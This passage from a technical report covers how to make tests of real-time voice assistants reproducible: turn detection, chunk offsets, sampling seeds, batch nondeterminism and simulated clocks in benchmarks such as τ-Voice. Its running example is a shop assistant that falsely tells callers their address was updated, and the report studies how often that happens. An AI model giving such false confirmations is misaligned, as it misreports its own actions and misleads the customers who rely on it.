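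| Interruption by the caller | on | off | Whether detected speech cuts off a reply |
| Removal of filler words | not offered | off | Whether "uh" or "yeah" can interrupt a reply |
| Idle timeout | optional, 5 to 30 seconds | not listed | Whether the assistant speaks up after a long silence |

Moving a test from one interface to the other can therefore change its result even if the model stays the same. By default, a caller who talks over the assistant cuts it off in OpenAI's interface but not in Microsoft's. Developers also tend to copy sample configurations, and a 300-millisecond pause counts as the end of speech in one of Microsoft's examples but not in another.

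The filter for filler words could affect the shop's orders. Microsoft's English list includes "yeah", and the service ignores the listed words while a reply is in progress. If the assistant asks "Shall I go ahead?" and the caller says "yeah" over the last word, the filter may discard the caller's consent. The order might then change only in runs without the filter.

The documentation isn't always a reliable guide to a session's settings. Microsoft's how-to page lists GPT-Realtime among the models that don't support end-of-utterance detection, but Microsoft recommends running its own evaluation harness, a program that plays recorded audio to Voice Live and scores the replies, with GPT-Realtime and that detection enabled. The how-to page and the harness's documentation may date from different times. The harness also defaults to a multilingual semantic detector, whereas the interface defaults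 to `server_vad`. The tester should therefore save and publish the configuration that the server returns after each update, instead of the one the program requested. In OpenAI's interface, the returned configuration includes every setting in effect.

The noise reduction setting belongs in the same record. OpenAI's noise reduction filters the audio before it reaches the voice-activity detector or the model, so changing it can affect both when a turn ends and which words the model recognizes.

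### Marking turn ends by hand

In both interfaces, the tester can turn off automatic detection by setting `turn_detection` to null. In OpenAI's interface, the program then streams the caller's audio, sends a command to commit it as one finished turn, and requests a reply. The program clears the audio buffer before the next turn. In the shop example, the program can commit the audio after "Mill Lane" in every run, so the pause after "fourteen" no longer affects when the assistant replies.

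This is a good way to find out whether a false confirmation depends on turn-taking. If the assistant still claims to have changed the address about as often when it always receives the complete request, premature turn ends are probably not the main cause. But the shop can't use that rate to predict what customers will encounter, because their calls will use the automatic detector. Microsoft calls the manual mode experimental in its harness, warns that the service returns audio replies less often in that mode, and recommends automatic detection for production evaluations. Counting those missing replies as model failures would attribute them to the wrong component.

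Alternatively, the tester can keep the detector running but stop it from controlling the conversation. OpenAI describes how to switch off automatic replies and interruptions while the server still reports when speech starts and stops. The program then requests each reply itself. The tester gets fixed turn ends and, from the same run, a record of where the detector would have placed them.

### How often a pause ends the turn

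A simple model shows how chunk boundaries can make a fixed recording unpredictable. Suppose a detector ends the turn after m consecutive chunks that contain no speech at all. Each chunk has length C, and the caller's pause has length d. Let u be the time from the start of the pause to the first chunk boundary. If the recording starts at a random point on the grid of chunks, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and C. The m silent chunks are complete at u + mC, so they fit into the pause only if u is at most d − mC. The probability that the pause ends the turn is therefore

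P = (d − mC)/C

limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the caller pauses for 500 milliseconds after "fourteen", and the detector needs two silent chunks of 200 milliseconds. If the first chunk boundary comes 60 milliseconds into the pause, the silent chunks run from 60 to 260 and from 260 to 460, and the turn ends. If the boundary comes at 140 milliseconds, the second chunk runs until 540 and includes the start of "Mill", so the assistant keeps listening. The probability that the turn ends is (500 − 400)/200, or 0.5. A detector that needs 20 silent chunks of 20 milliseconds also requires 400 milliseconds of silence, but the formula gives 5, which the limit reduces to 1, so this detector ends the turn every time.

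That is consistent, though not what the caller wanted. Shorter chunks narrow the range of pauses whose outcome depends on the offset, here from 400–600 milliseconds to 400–420, but they don't make a detector better at recognizing an unfinished sentence. A real detector may also count a chunk as silent when it contains a little speech. If up to a tenth of a 200-millisecond chunk could be speech, the pause would in effect gain 20 milliseconds at each end and the probability would rise to 0.7, but the uncertain range would still be 200 milliseconds wide.

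The uncertainty compounds over a conversation. Two runs agree at a pause if the turn ends in both or in neither, which has the probability

p² + (1 − p)²

where p is the chance that the pause ends the turn. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5, so two runs agree at all of ten independent pauses with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about once in 1,000 pairs. At p = 0.9 they agree at one pause with a probability of 0.82 and at all ten about 14% of the time. Even at p = 0.99, nearly one pair in five differs somewhere, and one difference is enough to make the conversation branch.

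Independence is a reasonable assumption when each of the caller's lines starts at its own random offset, as it may with a simulated caller. It doesn't hold for an uninterrupted recording, where one offset fixes the boundaries for all ten pauses. What matters then is how far apart the offsets of the two runs are. For 500-millisecond pauses at random places in the recording, with the two-chunk detector above, offsets that differ by δ milliseconds (up to 100) lead to different outcomes at a fraction δ/100 of the pauses. The probability of agreement at all ten is

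(1 − δ/100)¹⁰

which is 60% for a difference of 5 milliseconds and 11% for 20. With two entirely random offsets, the average is 9%. Starting the recording a single network chunk late is thus nearly as disruptive as starting it at random.

Published pause scores don't show how repeatable a model's behavior is. PersonaPlex's 62% could mean that it takes the turn at the same 62% of pauses in every run, or that it has a 62% chance of taking the turn at each pause. In the second case, two runs would agree at only about 53% of pauses. Distinguishing the two cases requires playing the same recordings more than once.

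### Measuring sensitivity to the offset

To keep the chunk boundaries at the same points in the recording in every run, the tester has to fix the network chunk size and the exact number of samples sent before the recording begins. Starting the recording by hand after the connection opens isn't precise enough. At 24,000 samples a second, an 80-millisecond frame holds 1,920 samples. One second of silence fills 12.5 frames, so a recording that follows it starts in the middle of a frame. This is harmless if it happens in every run. To start on a frame boundary, the tester can send 960 milliseconds of silence (12 frames) instead, provided the service counts frames from the first sample it receives.

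The test program has to send the caller's silence as audio samples. Some programs stop sending when the caller isn't talking, but a detector that counts silence in the received audio will then miss the pause. If the program sends nothing between "fourteen" and "Mill", the detector receives the two words with no gap, and the turn continues however long the caller waited. Samples of zero are enough to keep the stream going. Background noise recorded on the caller's line is more realistic, but a volume-based detector may treat it differently from zeros, so the tester should choose one and use the same samples in every run.

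The log should include each event the service sends to report that speech has started or stopped, with its position in the audio and its arrival time. OpenAI's interface also lets a client retrieve the caller's audio as it was after noise reduction and voice-activity detection. If the retrieved audio for "It's fourteen Mill Lane" ends at different points in two runs, the model received different input, and the tester doesn't need random sampling to explain a difference in its replies.

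A tester who controls the chunk boundaries can move them to see whether their position affects the outcome. For a detector with 200-millisecond chunks, the program adds 0, 50, 100 or 150 milliseconds of silence before the same recording and makes, say, ten runs at each shift. If the assistant replies during the pause in every run at 0 and 50 and in none at 100 and 150, the offset determines the outcome. If it does so in about half of the runs at every shift, the cause is something else, most likely the model's random sampling. A shift of 200 milliseconds serves as a control because it returns the boundaries to the same places relative to the speech, so the results should match those with no shift. This test should use a WebSocket, because WebRTC can stretch the audio, which would also move the boundaries.

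Providers of hosted models often don't publish the length of the decision chunk. To estimate it, the tester can increase the shift in small steps, perhaps of 20 milliseconds, and look for a repeating pattern in the replies. If the replies change at 60 milliseconds, change back at 160, then change again at 260 and back at 360, the chunk is probably 200 milliseconds long. If no pattern appears, either the chunks are very short or the service doesn't keep their boundaries fixed relative to the incoming audio. A simulated clock exchanges audio in steps of fixed length, which adds another grid, and the tester can shift the recording against that grid in the same way.

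Once the shop knows that the offset matters, it should compare its old and new assistants at the same set of evenly spaced offsets. If it used only one offset, the old assistant might happen to do well there and the new one badly. Using several also gives a better estimate of what customers will encounter, because callers pause without regard for where the chunks begin.

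## Random sampling, server arithmetic and the simulated caller

Once the tester has fixed the timing and the chunk boundaries, the shop's assistant receives the same audio in every run. It may still answer "Let me check" in one run and "Sure, I've updated your address" in the next, because the model draws its tokens at random and the server's arithmetic can change slightly with how many other people are using it. If a program plays the caller, the caller's half of the conversation varies too.

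### Temperature and seeds

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, "Let" with a score of 2 and "Sure" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. At 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

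Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but it also changes the system under test. If the false confirmation begins with an unlikely token, the assistant will never choose that token at temperature 0, and the tester may conclude that the fault is gone. Customers will still encounter it when the assistant runs at a higher temperature.

A seed makes the draws repeatable without changing the temperature. For example, the software might choose "Let" if the next random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.73 and "Sure" otherwise. The same seed gives the same choices only if the software makes the same draws in the same order. If the model processes one more chunk in the second run, every later draw uses a different number. A speech model that generates audio at the rate of Mimi, Moshi's audio converter, makes 100 draws per second of audio, plus any draws for text. The software may use separate temperatures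 for text and audio tokens, so the tester should record both.

The seed may also have to cover the step that turns tokens into sound. *DuplexCadence* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vocoder in MiniCPM-o 4.5, which produces the final waveform, draws random numbers every time it runs. Two runs with identical tokens can therefore still produce different audio.

### Rounding and batch size

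As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the sampling but not the arithmetic that produces the scores. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from very long sums, and a different order can change their last digits. If "Let" scores 2.0001 and "Sure" scores 2.0000, such a change may be enough to reverse their ranking, so that the assistant says a different word even at temperature 0. The same small changes can make a seeded run diverge when a random number falls almost exactly on the boundary between two tokens.

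Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the same request can produce different results mainly because the batch size changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. People often blame the parallel processors in a graphics chip (GPU) instead, because they may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. However, a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

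To test this, the company asked the text model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

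That is 62% longer than standard, which could make a live speech model miss its deadlines. A tester who runs one conversation at a time may have enough spare GPU time for it, since the GPU in Bian and colleagues' experiments was idle for most of each listening chunk.

The slowdown from deterministic inference has since shrunk a good deal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, in the same month. Its rival vLLM took the same approach. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. It proposes using the fast kernels, then checking the tokens and rolling back any that don't match. This seems a poor fit for live speech, because a model can't take back audio the caller has already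 heard. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to fixed shapes, and achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance the values that servers use to choose among them. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. It also reproduced 512 sampled answers bit for bit at temperature 1 when they were batched with different requests. Its answers are reproducible only within one deployment, with the same model, hardware and settings. In SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

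Xin and colleagues also measured the effect of server load alone. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at temperature 0 under three levels of load, using standard SGLang. The text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. A benchmark that scores only final answers would therefore miss most of this variation. The wording also matters in a conversation because the caller responds to it.

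Outputs can differ even when the server handles one request at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) attributes some of these differences to prefix caching, which reuses stored computations for text the server has already processed. Testers should therefore start each run with an empty cache. These results all come from text models, but speech models depend on the same kinds of sums and generate many more tokens per second of conversation.

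### Bit-identical speech

Kim and colleagues report exact repetition for PersonaPlex and MiniCPM-o, but not for Raon, which was unseeded. This repetition depended on the setup as well as the seeds. Each model had its own GPU, so no other requests shared its batch. Each kept one voice and its official sampling settings, and a simulated clock kept out network jitter.

Kim and colleagues don't report comparing the audio of two repeated runs, which would be worthwhile. MiniCPM-o computes in the background and can fall up to two chunks behind before the clock waits for it. If its speech reached the other model a few frames later in the second run, the other model might respond differently even with the same seed.

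Gao and colleagues did compare the audio, though for a different purpose. They rewrote the software that turns MiniCPM-o's speech tokens into sound, made it 2.85 times as fast, and required every byte of its output to match the original's. Both versions received the same seed and input audio, and each started in a fresh process. In six comparisons of the complete live model, the tokens and audio matched exactly.

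These comparisons used deterministic kernels, and Gao and colleagues warn that without them even the original software's output can differ from one process to the next. The input was also fixed, so no caller could react to a difference. The result shows that a local speech model can repeat its output exactly, but it is little evidence about a hosted one. An update meant only to make a model faster can end exact repetition. When Gao and colleagues used PyTorch's own compiler to speed up the same stage, the output bytes changed.

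### Two text studies at temperature 0

Two studies of text models differ widely in how much variation they found at temperature 0. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tool-calling requests ten times each on three hosted models. Only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the requests switched between pass and fail at least once. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, compared two runs of a coding agent on web projects with up to 20 tasks each. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between the runs, and with a second model, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did.

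The gap is wider than it looks, because the first study ran each item ten times, giving it more chances to change. An item that flips can differ in at most 25 of the 45 pairs of runs, so even for the least stable model, two runs disagreed on at most 1.5% of the items on average.

A plausible explanation, which neither study tested, is that the coding agent's interactions were much longer. Each of the 150 requests ended after one response. The coding agent could call its model up to 30 times in one attempt, and what it read at each step depended on what had happened before. Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to servers that started at different speeds, commands that timed out and files listed in a different order. If each step had an independent 1.5% chance of changing the outcome, eight steps would be enough to produce a similar rate:

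1 − 0.985⁸ ≈ 11%

There are other possible explanations. If the agent failed a task twice, the benchmark skipped the rest of that project, so one early difference could flip many later tasks. In only one of the two runs, the agent also received additional feedback after some failed attempts. Yang and colleagues compare only first attempts and treat every difference as noise. But feedback that rescues one task also lets the agent attempt the next, so some of the flips may come from the feedback. It can't explain all of them, because on one project where neither run had the additional feedback, the share of tasks completed fell from 50% to zero.

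A call to the shop is more like the coding projects. It takes several turns, it depends on tools, and an early misunderstanding affects everything that follows. Chen and colleagues warn against applying their result to agents of this kind. The shop should expect more variation than they reported, even at temperature 0.

### The caller as a second random system

The simulated caller is usually a language model with a synthetic voice, so it has the same sources of randomness as the assistant. It might say "I've moved since I ordered" in one run and "I need to change where my parcel's going" in the next. Fixing the caller's random seed helps only until the assistant's replies differ between runs.

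Chen and colleagues also tried four versions of each request with the same meaning, for example with a general instruction to use the tools added at the start. The average scores hardly changed, but different items passed. They report that the spread between wordings was 11 to 58 times the spread between reruns. That seems misleading, because it compares differences on single items with differences in the average of 150 items. Using the rerun spread for single items, which their appendix gives, the ratio is about 4.5 for the smallest model, 1.7 for Gemini and 1 for the third. Wording still had more effect than rerunning for two of the three models, but by far less than the reported ratios suggest.

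The simulated caller's voice adds variation even when the words are the same. A speech synthesizer that uses random sampling may pause for 380 milliseconds after "fourteen" in one run and 520 in the next. If the caller's turn ends after 500 milliseconds of silence, only the second pause is long enough to end it.

The best evidence on pacing comes from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-Realtime as an examiner to lead each of three speech models through a series of goals, such as booking a table and then confirming the details. A slow version of the examiner spoke only after the model had finished or had paused for a long time. A fast version could move on as soon as the model had met a goal, even if the model was still talking. A language model then scored the transcripts from 1 to 5.

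| Model | Examiner | Handling corrections | Tracking people and things | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | fast | 2.74 | 2.62 | 3.94 |
| Freeze-Omni | slow | 3.50 | 2.86 | 4.27 |
| Moshi | fast | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.67 |
| Moshi | slow | 3.46 | 3.84 | 3.51 |
| GPT-Realtime | fast | 4.02 | 4.51 | 4.44 |
| GPT-Realtime | slow | 3.94 | 4.12 | 4.53 |

With a slower examiner, Moshi gained 1.08 points on keeping track of people and things while GPT-Realtime lost 0.39, which cut GPT-Realtime's lead from 1.75 points to 0.28. Someone who repeated the test with the slower examiner could reasonably conclude that the two models were almost equal. Lin and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise, though a change of more than a point is harder to dismiss.

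They also say that synthetic speech gives every model identical acoustic conditions. This seems too strong, because GPT-Realtime produces the examiner's speech live, and its words and intonation can change between conversations. The published pacing settings also aren't enough to reproduce the two examiners. The settings differ only in whether incoming speech can cut off the examiner's reply, which wouldn't make the examiner interrupt anyone. A replication would also need the examiners' full instructions.

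### When a hosted model changes

A provider can update a hosted model without announcing it, so a test repeated a month later may measure a different system. Chen and colleagues call the models they tested "time-bound API products rather than immutable model artifacts". Their program recorded the model version that the server returned with every response, and would have stopped the experiment if the version had changed.

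They also logged system fingerprints, codes that indicate the server's configuration. One model returned 11 different fingerprints and another returned 8. Runs with the same fingerprint differed about as much as runs with different ones, so a new fingerprint doesn't by itself show that the model behaves differently. A model's behaviour can also change while its version name stays the same, because the provider may have altered the serving software or the safety filters around it.

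The simulated caller can change in the same way. Moshi runs on the tester's own machine, but its scores in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* depend on a hosted examiner, GPT-Realtime. If OpenAI updated that model, Moshi's scores could change even if Moshi stayed the same.

### A procedure for controlling randomness and detecting drift

The tester should start by pinning versions. For hosted models, the tester should request a dated version where the provider offers one, because a general name may later point to a newer model. For local models, the tester should record the weights, the software libraries, the type of GPU, the sampling settings and the number of conversations that shared each GPU. The same applies to the caller's language model and voice.

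Next, the tester should cache the caller's synthetic speech. The program saves the audio the first time the caller says a sentence and plays the saved file whenever the same sentence comes up again in the same voice. This removes variation in pronunciation and pauses, and it saves money. Caching works only when the words match exactly, so it helps much more with a caller that chooses from prepared lines than with one that writes freely.

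Every component that accepts a seed should have its own random-number generator. If the caller and the assistant share one, a single extra draw by the caller changes every later draw by the assistant. To check a local model, the tester can run the same conversation twice in fresh processes and compare the output files byte by byte. If the files differ, the tester can compare the logged tokens. Different tokens from identical input point to the sampling or the arithmetic, while identical tokens with different audio point to the vocoder. After this check, each measured run should use a new seed, logged so that an engineer can reproduce a failure.

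To detect drift, the shop can rerun a small set of reference scenarios every week and immediately before any important comparison. Prepared recordings are best where possible, because they remove the caller's randomness. The scenarios should be run on both the hosted model and a local open model that never changes. If both models' scores change, the test program or the scoring has probably changed. If only the hosted model's scores change, the hosted model is the more likely cause.

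Behaviours that occur about half the time, such as replying during a particular pause, are useful here because their rates can move in either direction. They still need a fair number of runs. With 100 independent runs each week and a true rate of 50%, the measured rates for two weeks will often differ by several percentage points, and by more than 14 points about one time in 20. If the reference scores shift by more than chance can explain, the shop should rerun its old and new assistants side by side instead of comparing the new one with last month's results.

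## Running the conversation on a simulated clock

A simulated caller needs time to write and voice each line. Ray and colleagues report that this took about 1.5 seconds or less in 95% of cases in τ-Voice. On a live connection, the shop's assistant would receive silence during that time. It might say "Are you still there?" in one run and wait in the next, depending on the load on the caller's language model.

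A simulated clock avoids this by counting audio samples instead of seconds. At 24,000 samples a second, 4,800 samples last 200 milliseconds. Once each side has received that many samples, the clock moves forward 200 milliseconds, a step called a tick, whether the exchange took a tenth of a second or ten seconds of real time.

### How τ-Voice exchanges audio

τ-Voice's orchestrator, the program that passes audio between the caller and the assistant, uses ticks of 200 milliseconds by default. In each tick, it sends the assistant 200 milliseconds of the caller's audio and takes 200 milliseconds of the assistant's audio in return. If one side isn't talking, its share is silence or background noise. Both directions carry audio in every tick, so the two sides can talk at once.

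The caller's waits are all counted in ticks. The caller answers once the assistant has been silent for one second (five ticks), and stops talking one second after the assistant interrupts. While the assistant is speaking, a language model decides every two seconds (ten ticks) whether the caller should interrupt. The simulated clock pauses during that decision, so Ray and colleagues could choose GPT-4.1 to play the caller because it did the job well, without worrying about its speed.

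The service may send the assistant's speech faster than anyone could listen to it, so the orchestrator keeps the surplus in a buffer. In each tick, it takes whatever was left in the buffer, adds the new audio, and plays the first 200 milliseconds. The remainder stays in the buffer unless the caller interrupts, in which case the orchestrator throws it away. If n_t is the new audio in tick t, a_t the audio played, B_t the buffer afterwards and τ the length of a tick, then

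a_t = (B_(t−1) ⊕ n_t)[0 : τ]

B_t = ∅ if the caller interrupts, and otherwise (B_(t−1) ⊕ n_t)[τ : end]

where ⊕ joins two pieces of audio and the square brackets select a stretch of the result.

Suppose the assistant's service sends 500 milliseconds of speech at once, and the caller interrupts in the next tick.

| Tick | New audio (ms) | Buffer before (ms) | Speech played (ms) | What the caller does | Buffer after (ms) |
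|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 200 | listens | 300 |
| 2 | 0 | 300 | 200 | interrupts | 0 (100 discarded) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 (200 of silence) | talks | 0 |

Without the interruption, the assistant would have played its last 100 milliseconds of speech in tick 3. Under these equations, the speech in tick 2 still plays to the end, so an interruption takes effect at the next tick boundary. On the simulated clock, the same interruption cuts the same speech at the same sample in every run, whereas in a live test the stopping point depends on the network and the player.

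### What the caller's program reads

τ-Voice's caller doesn't listen to the assistant's voice. Its language model reads the assistant's transcript, which often arrives before or after the corresponding audio. If it read the whole transcript at once, the caller could react to words that the assistant hadn't spoken yet. The orchestrator therefore releases the text in proportion to the audio played:

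characters released = (audio played ÷ total audio in the utterance) × characters in the transcript

If the 500 milliseconds of speech in the table are the words "Okay, done", the transcript has ten characters. The caller's program has received four of them ("Okay") after tick 1 and eight ("Okay, do") after tick 2, and it never receives the rest. If the address hasn't changed, the interruption has cut off a false confirmation before the caller could understand it.

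The formula assumes that the assistant speaks at an even rate. Suppose a four-second reply consists of "One moment.", a pause, and "I've updated your address.", with the second sentence starting after 2.4 seconds. At that point the orchestrator has played 60% of the audio and released 60% of the text, up to "I've updat". The caller's program can react to the confirmation before the assistant has spoken any of it. The tester should use the recorded audio rather than the released text to establish what a caller could have heard.

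The orchestrator also has to put overlapping speech in order, because a language model reads one line after another. If one side speaks entirely within the other's turn, the orchestrator splits the longer turn where the shorter one ends and inserts the shorter one there. Otherwise, the turn that started first comes first. The same overlap therefore always produces the same written history for the caller's program.

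### Noise and lost audio from a seed

τ-Voice can also disturb the caller's audio. In its realistic condition, bursts such as a dog bark or a car horn follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate, here one a minute. A three-minute call would contain three bursts on average, but about one call in 20 would contain none. Coughs and remarks to someone else in the room follow another such process, at 0.7 a minute, and each of the caller's utterances has a 20% chance of sounding muffled.

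The orchestrator simulates lost audio with the Gilbert-Elliott model, in which a connection switches at random between a good state and a bad one. In τ-Voice, the connection loses no frames in the good state and loses each frame with a probability of 20% in the bad state. To lose 2% of frames on average, it has to spend a tenth of its time in the bad state, so the losses come in clusters.

Even with a fixed seed for these disturbances, conversations can diverge between runs, so a dog's bark at 41 seconds may cover the house number "fourteen" in one run and fall in a pause in another. A test of whether the bark makes the assistant mishear the number should play the bark when the number is spoken instead of at a fixed time.

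Ray and colleagues name the language models on both sides of the conversation as the remaining source of randomness. The caller's synthetic voice may also vary, because it comes from a hosted service.

### The five-second delay check

While the simulated clock stands still, the assistant's service receives no audio but keeps running. To test whether this disturbs the assistant, Ray and colleagues added artificial response delays of five seconds, and observed no adverse effects on the assistants' behaviour. This is useful evidence that the services tolerate pauses, because five seconds is far longer than their caller usually takes. But their one-sentence report of the check gives neither the number of conversations nor the measure of behaviour. They would presumably have noticed if the assistants had fallen silent, but they might have missed a subtler change, such as a rise in false confirmations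 from 2% to 4%.

The check was meant to show that real time doesn't matter, so the simulated clock presumably stood still during the delays and neither side received five seconds of silence. The result therefore doesn't show how an assistant or a caller behaves while a tool takes five seconds on a real call.

A pause might even help the assistant, and a tester looking only for adverse effects would miss this. Ray and colleagues define the new audio in a tick as whatever the service sends during the tick's real duration. If that includes the 1.5 seconds the caller's program spends on a decision, the service gets 1.5 seconds of computing time while the simulated clock advances by only 0.2. An answer that would be late on a real telephone call then seems prompt. The gain would also vary from run to run with the load on the caller's language model, and a simulated clock should remove such variation.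 To check for this, a tester can log the real duration of every tick and see whether replies start sooner, in simulated time, after long ticks.

### A shared clock for local models

Kim and colleagues had more control because they ran both sides of each conversation on their own machines. Their framework, DyaFDB, advances the two models together in 80-millisecond ticks. In every tick, each model receives the audio the other produced in the previous tick, so neither has to wait for the other's current output and the program can run both at the same time. A conversation can run faster or slower than real time.

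This arrangement works best with a model that, like PersonaPlex, computes one frame each time the program calls it and then stops. If PersonaPlex takes 300 milliseconds to compute an 80-millisecond frame, the other model gets its next frame later in real time but at the same point on the shared clock. Real time still matters somewhat for the other two models. Raon's gateway has to keep up with the frame clock, so each model had its own GPU. The clock sometimes has to pause for MiniCPM-o, whose conversations took up to 1.3 times as long as the audio they contained.

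The one-tick delay limits how quickly the two sides can react to each other. If one model makes a sound in tick 10, the other receives it in tick 11, and any reaction reaches the first model in tick 12. The shortest round trip is therefore two ticks, which is 160 milliseconds in DyaFDB and would be 400 milliseconds with 200-millisecond ticks. This delay is the same in every run, like a constant network delay, but it can change how long two voices overlap. Results from clocks with different tick lengths aren't directly comparable on measures like overlap, so the tick length belongs in the published settings.

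Kim and colleagues contrast their clock with *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, which streams in real time because its examiner is a hosted service. A shared clock like theirs requires control of both models.

### Tool results on the next tick

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) builds on τ-Voice's orchestrator to test five hosted voice systems. In most scenarios, the assistant answers calls to institutions such as a bank or an insurer, and in the others it guides a pedestrian through a city. The tick remains 200 milliseconds, and each side receives the other's audio from the previous tick. The tools are simulated and always return results on the next tick, so the audio never stalls during a database search. According to Bhosale and colleagues, a model's latency never shifts an event on the timeline, so slow and fast systems produce comparable records.

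This seems too strong. On their turn-taking score, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came last with 0.39 and GPT-Realtime-2.1 came first with 0.65. Bhosale and colleagues attribute Gemini's low score to its pauses when it calls tools, but a tool result that arrives after 200 milliseconds can't by itself explain a long pause. Either the silence is in Gemini's audio, or some of Gemini's computing time still passes on the simulated clock, which τ-Voice's definition of new audio would allow.

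Real time also affected the scores through a time limit. Each conversation could last at most 1,200 simulated seconds and 1,200 real seconds. Of the 3,375 calls to institutions, 302 ran slower than real time and were cut off at the real limit. All of them scored zero. A slow server could thus turn a success into a failure even if every word up to that point was the same. The tester should limit conversations in ticks and make the real-time limit long enough to stop only runs that have hung.

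In the pedestrian scenarios, Amazon's service ended sessions with its Nova 2 Sonic model when they reached a limit that the tester can't control. If a provider measures this kind of limit in real time, every pause in the simulated clock uses up part of the session, and a long conversation may end early for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Services whose clock can't stop

τ-Voice depends on services that date events by the amount of audio they have received. Ray and colleagues report that this holds for OpenAI's Realtime interface, Google's Gemini Live and xAI's voice interface, and that they can run a session at any pace without changing what the assistant hears. OpenAI rules this out for GPT-Live, whose stream a test program can't pause. OpenAI draws the same contrast between its own systems. An earlier turn-based one could tolerate some variation in when audio arrived, but a live one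 has to deliver every frame on schedule.

Before building a simulated clock for another service, the tester should check whether that service measures time by the amount of audio received or by a real clock. One way is to send the same recording at normal speed and then at half speed, with twice the interval between chunks. If the service reports that the caller stopped speaking at 6.5 seconds both times, its speech detector probably counts audio. If the second figure is close to 13 seconds, the detector counts real time. The tester should also compare replies from several runs at each speed, because a service can count audio in its detector and still use a real-time timer elsewhere.

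With GPT-Live, the tester can still control how evenly the audio arrives by sending every frame on schedule. If the caller's program is late with a sentence, the harness can't pause the conversation, so it has to send silence, and the assistant may respond to it.

This limits the choice of caller. OpenAI uses a second GPT-Live session, with a small, fast backend model, and lets that session determine when to speak. Pauses and interruptions then arise from the interaction between the caller and the model being tested, which is probably more natural but harder to repeat. τ-Voice controls when the caller speaks through a separate set of rules, which a tester can set precisely. A caller that plays prepared lines from saved audio files is easier to time, but it can respond only to what its designer anticipated.

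OpenAI's harness places all events on one continuously advancing timeline and records the caller and the assistant on separate stereo channels. An analyst can therefore measure pauses and overlaps afterward, although they can't be fixed in advance. The harness's `tick_ms` setting defaults to 200 milliseconds, the same as τ-Voice's tick, but it controls only how the harness reports events, not when audio moves. Two published tests that both report "200-millisecond ticks" may therefore have used different clocks.

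### Behaviour that depends on latency

A test that removes latency can't measure the behaviour that latency causes. False confirmations in the shop may well be an example. Suppose the address change takes six seconds. τ-Voice's caller can speak again after five seconds of its own silence, and is instructed to ask something like "Are you still there?" when the assistant has been silent for a while. On a real call, a caller like this would speak before the tool had finished, and the assistant might answer, "Yes, I've updated your address." If the test delivers the tool result on the next tick, the caller never asks. The shop could then measure a false confirmation rate of 2% in the test and find a higher rate among its customers.

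OpenAI's restaurant booking showed that waits of several seconds are realistic. Ray and colleagues name tool latency as future work, and Bhosale and colleagues list instant tools and patient callers among their limitations. In their pedestrian scenarios, the pedestrian can keep walking while the assistant computes, so an instruction such as "turn left here" may be wrong by the time it arrives. This can happen less often when the clock hides more of the assistant's latency.

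Hidden latency could also change a ranking. Ray and colleagues report that the best score on τ-Voice rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The largest jump, 29 percentage points, came from an xAI model that reasons before it answers. A telephone caller has to wait while a model reasons. If the simulated clock pauses for some of that time, the model's lead may be smaller on real calls. Hidden latency probably doesn't explain the whole 29-point jump, but it could matter when two models are a few points apart.

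A simulated clock can still include latency. If the shop's database takes six seconds, the orchestrator can hold back the tool result for 30 ticks instead of delivering it on the next one. Every run then has the same delay, which makes a failure easier to reproduce than with a real database whose response time varies. But the tester has to know how long the delays are on real calls, because a wrong guess would make the test conditions differ from those calls.

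### Comparing simulated and real-time runs

A team that runs most of its tests on a simulated clock should therefore repeat some of them in real time. The repeated tests should include scenarios with tool calls and interruptions, where latency is most likely to matter, and a few simple questions that need no tool. The simulated and real-time runs need the same version of the assistant, the same noise seeds and the same connection to the service, and the tester should alternate between the two clocks.

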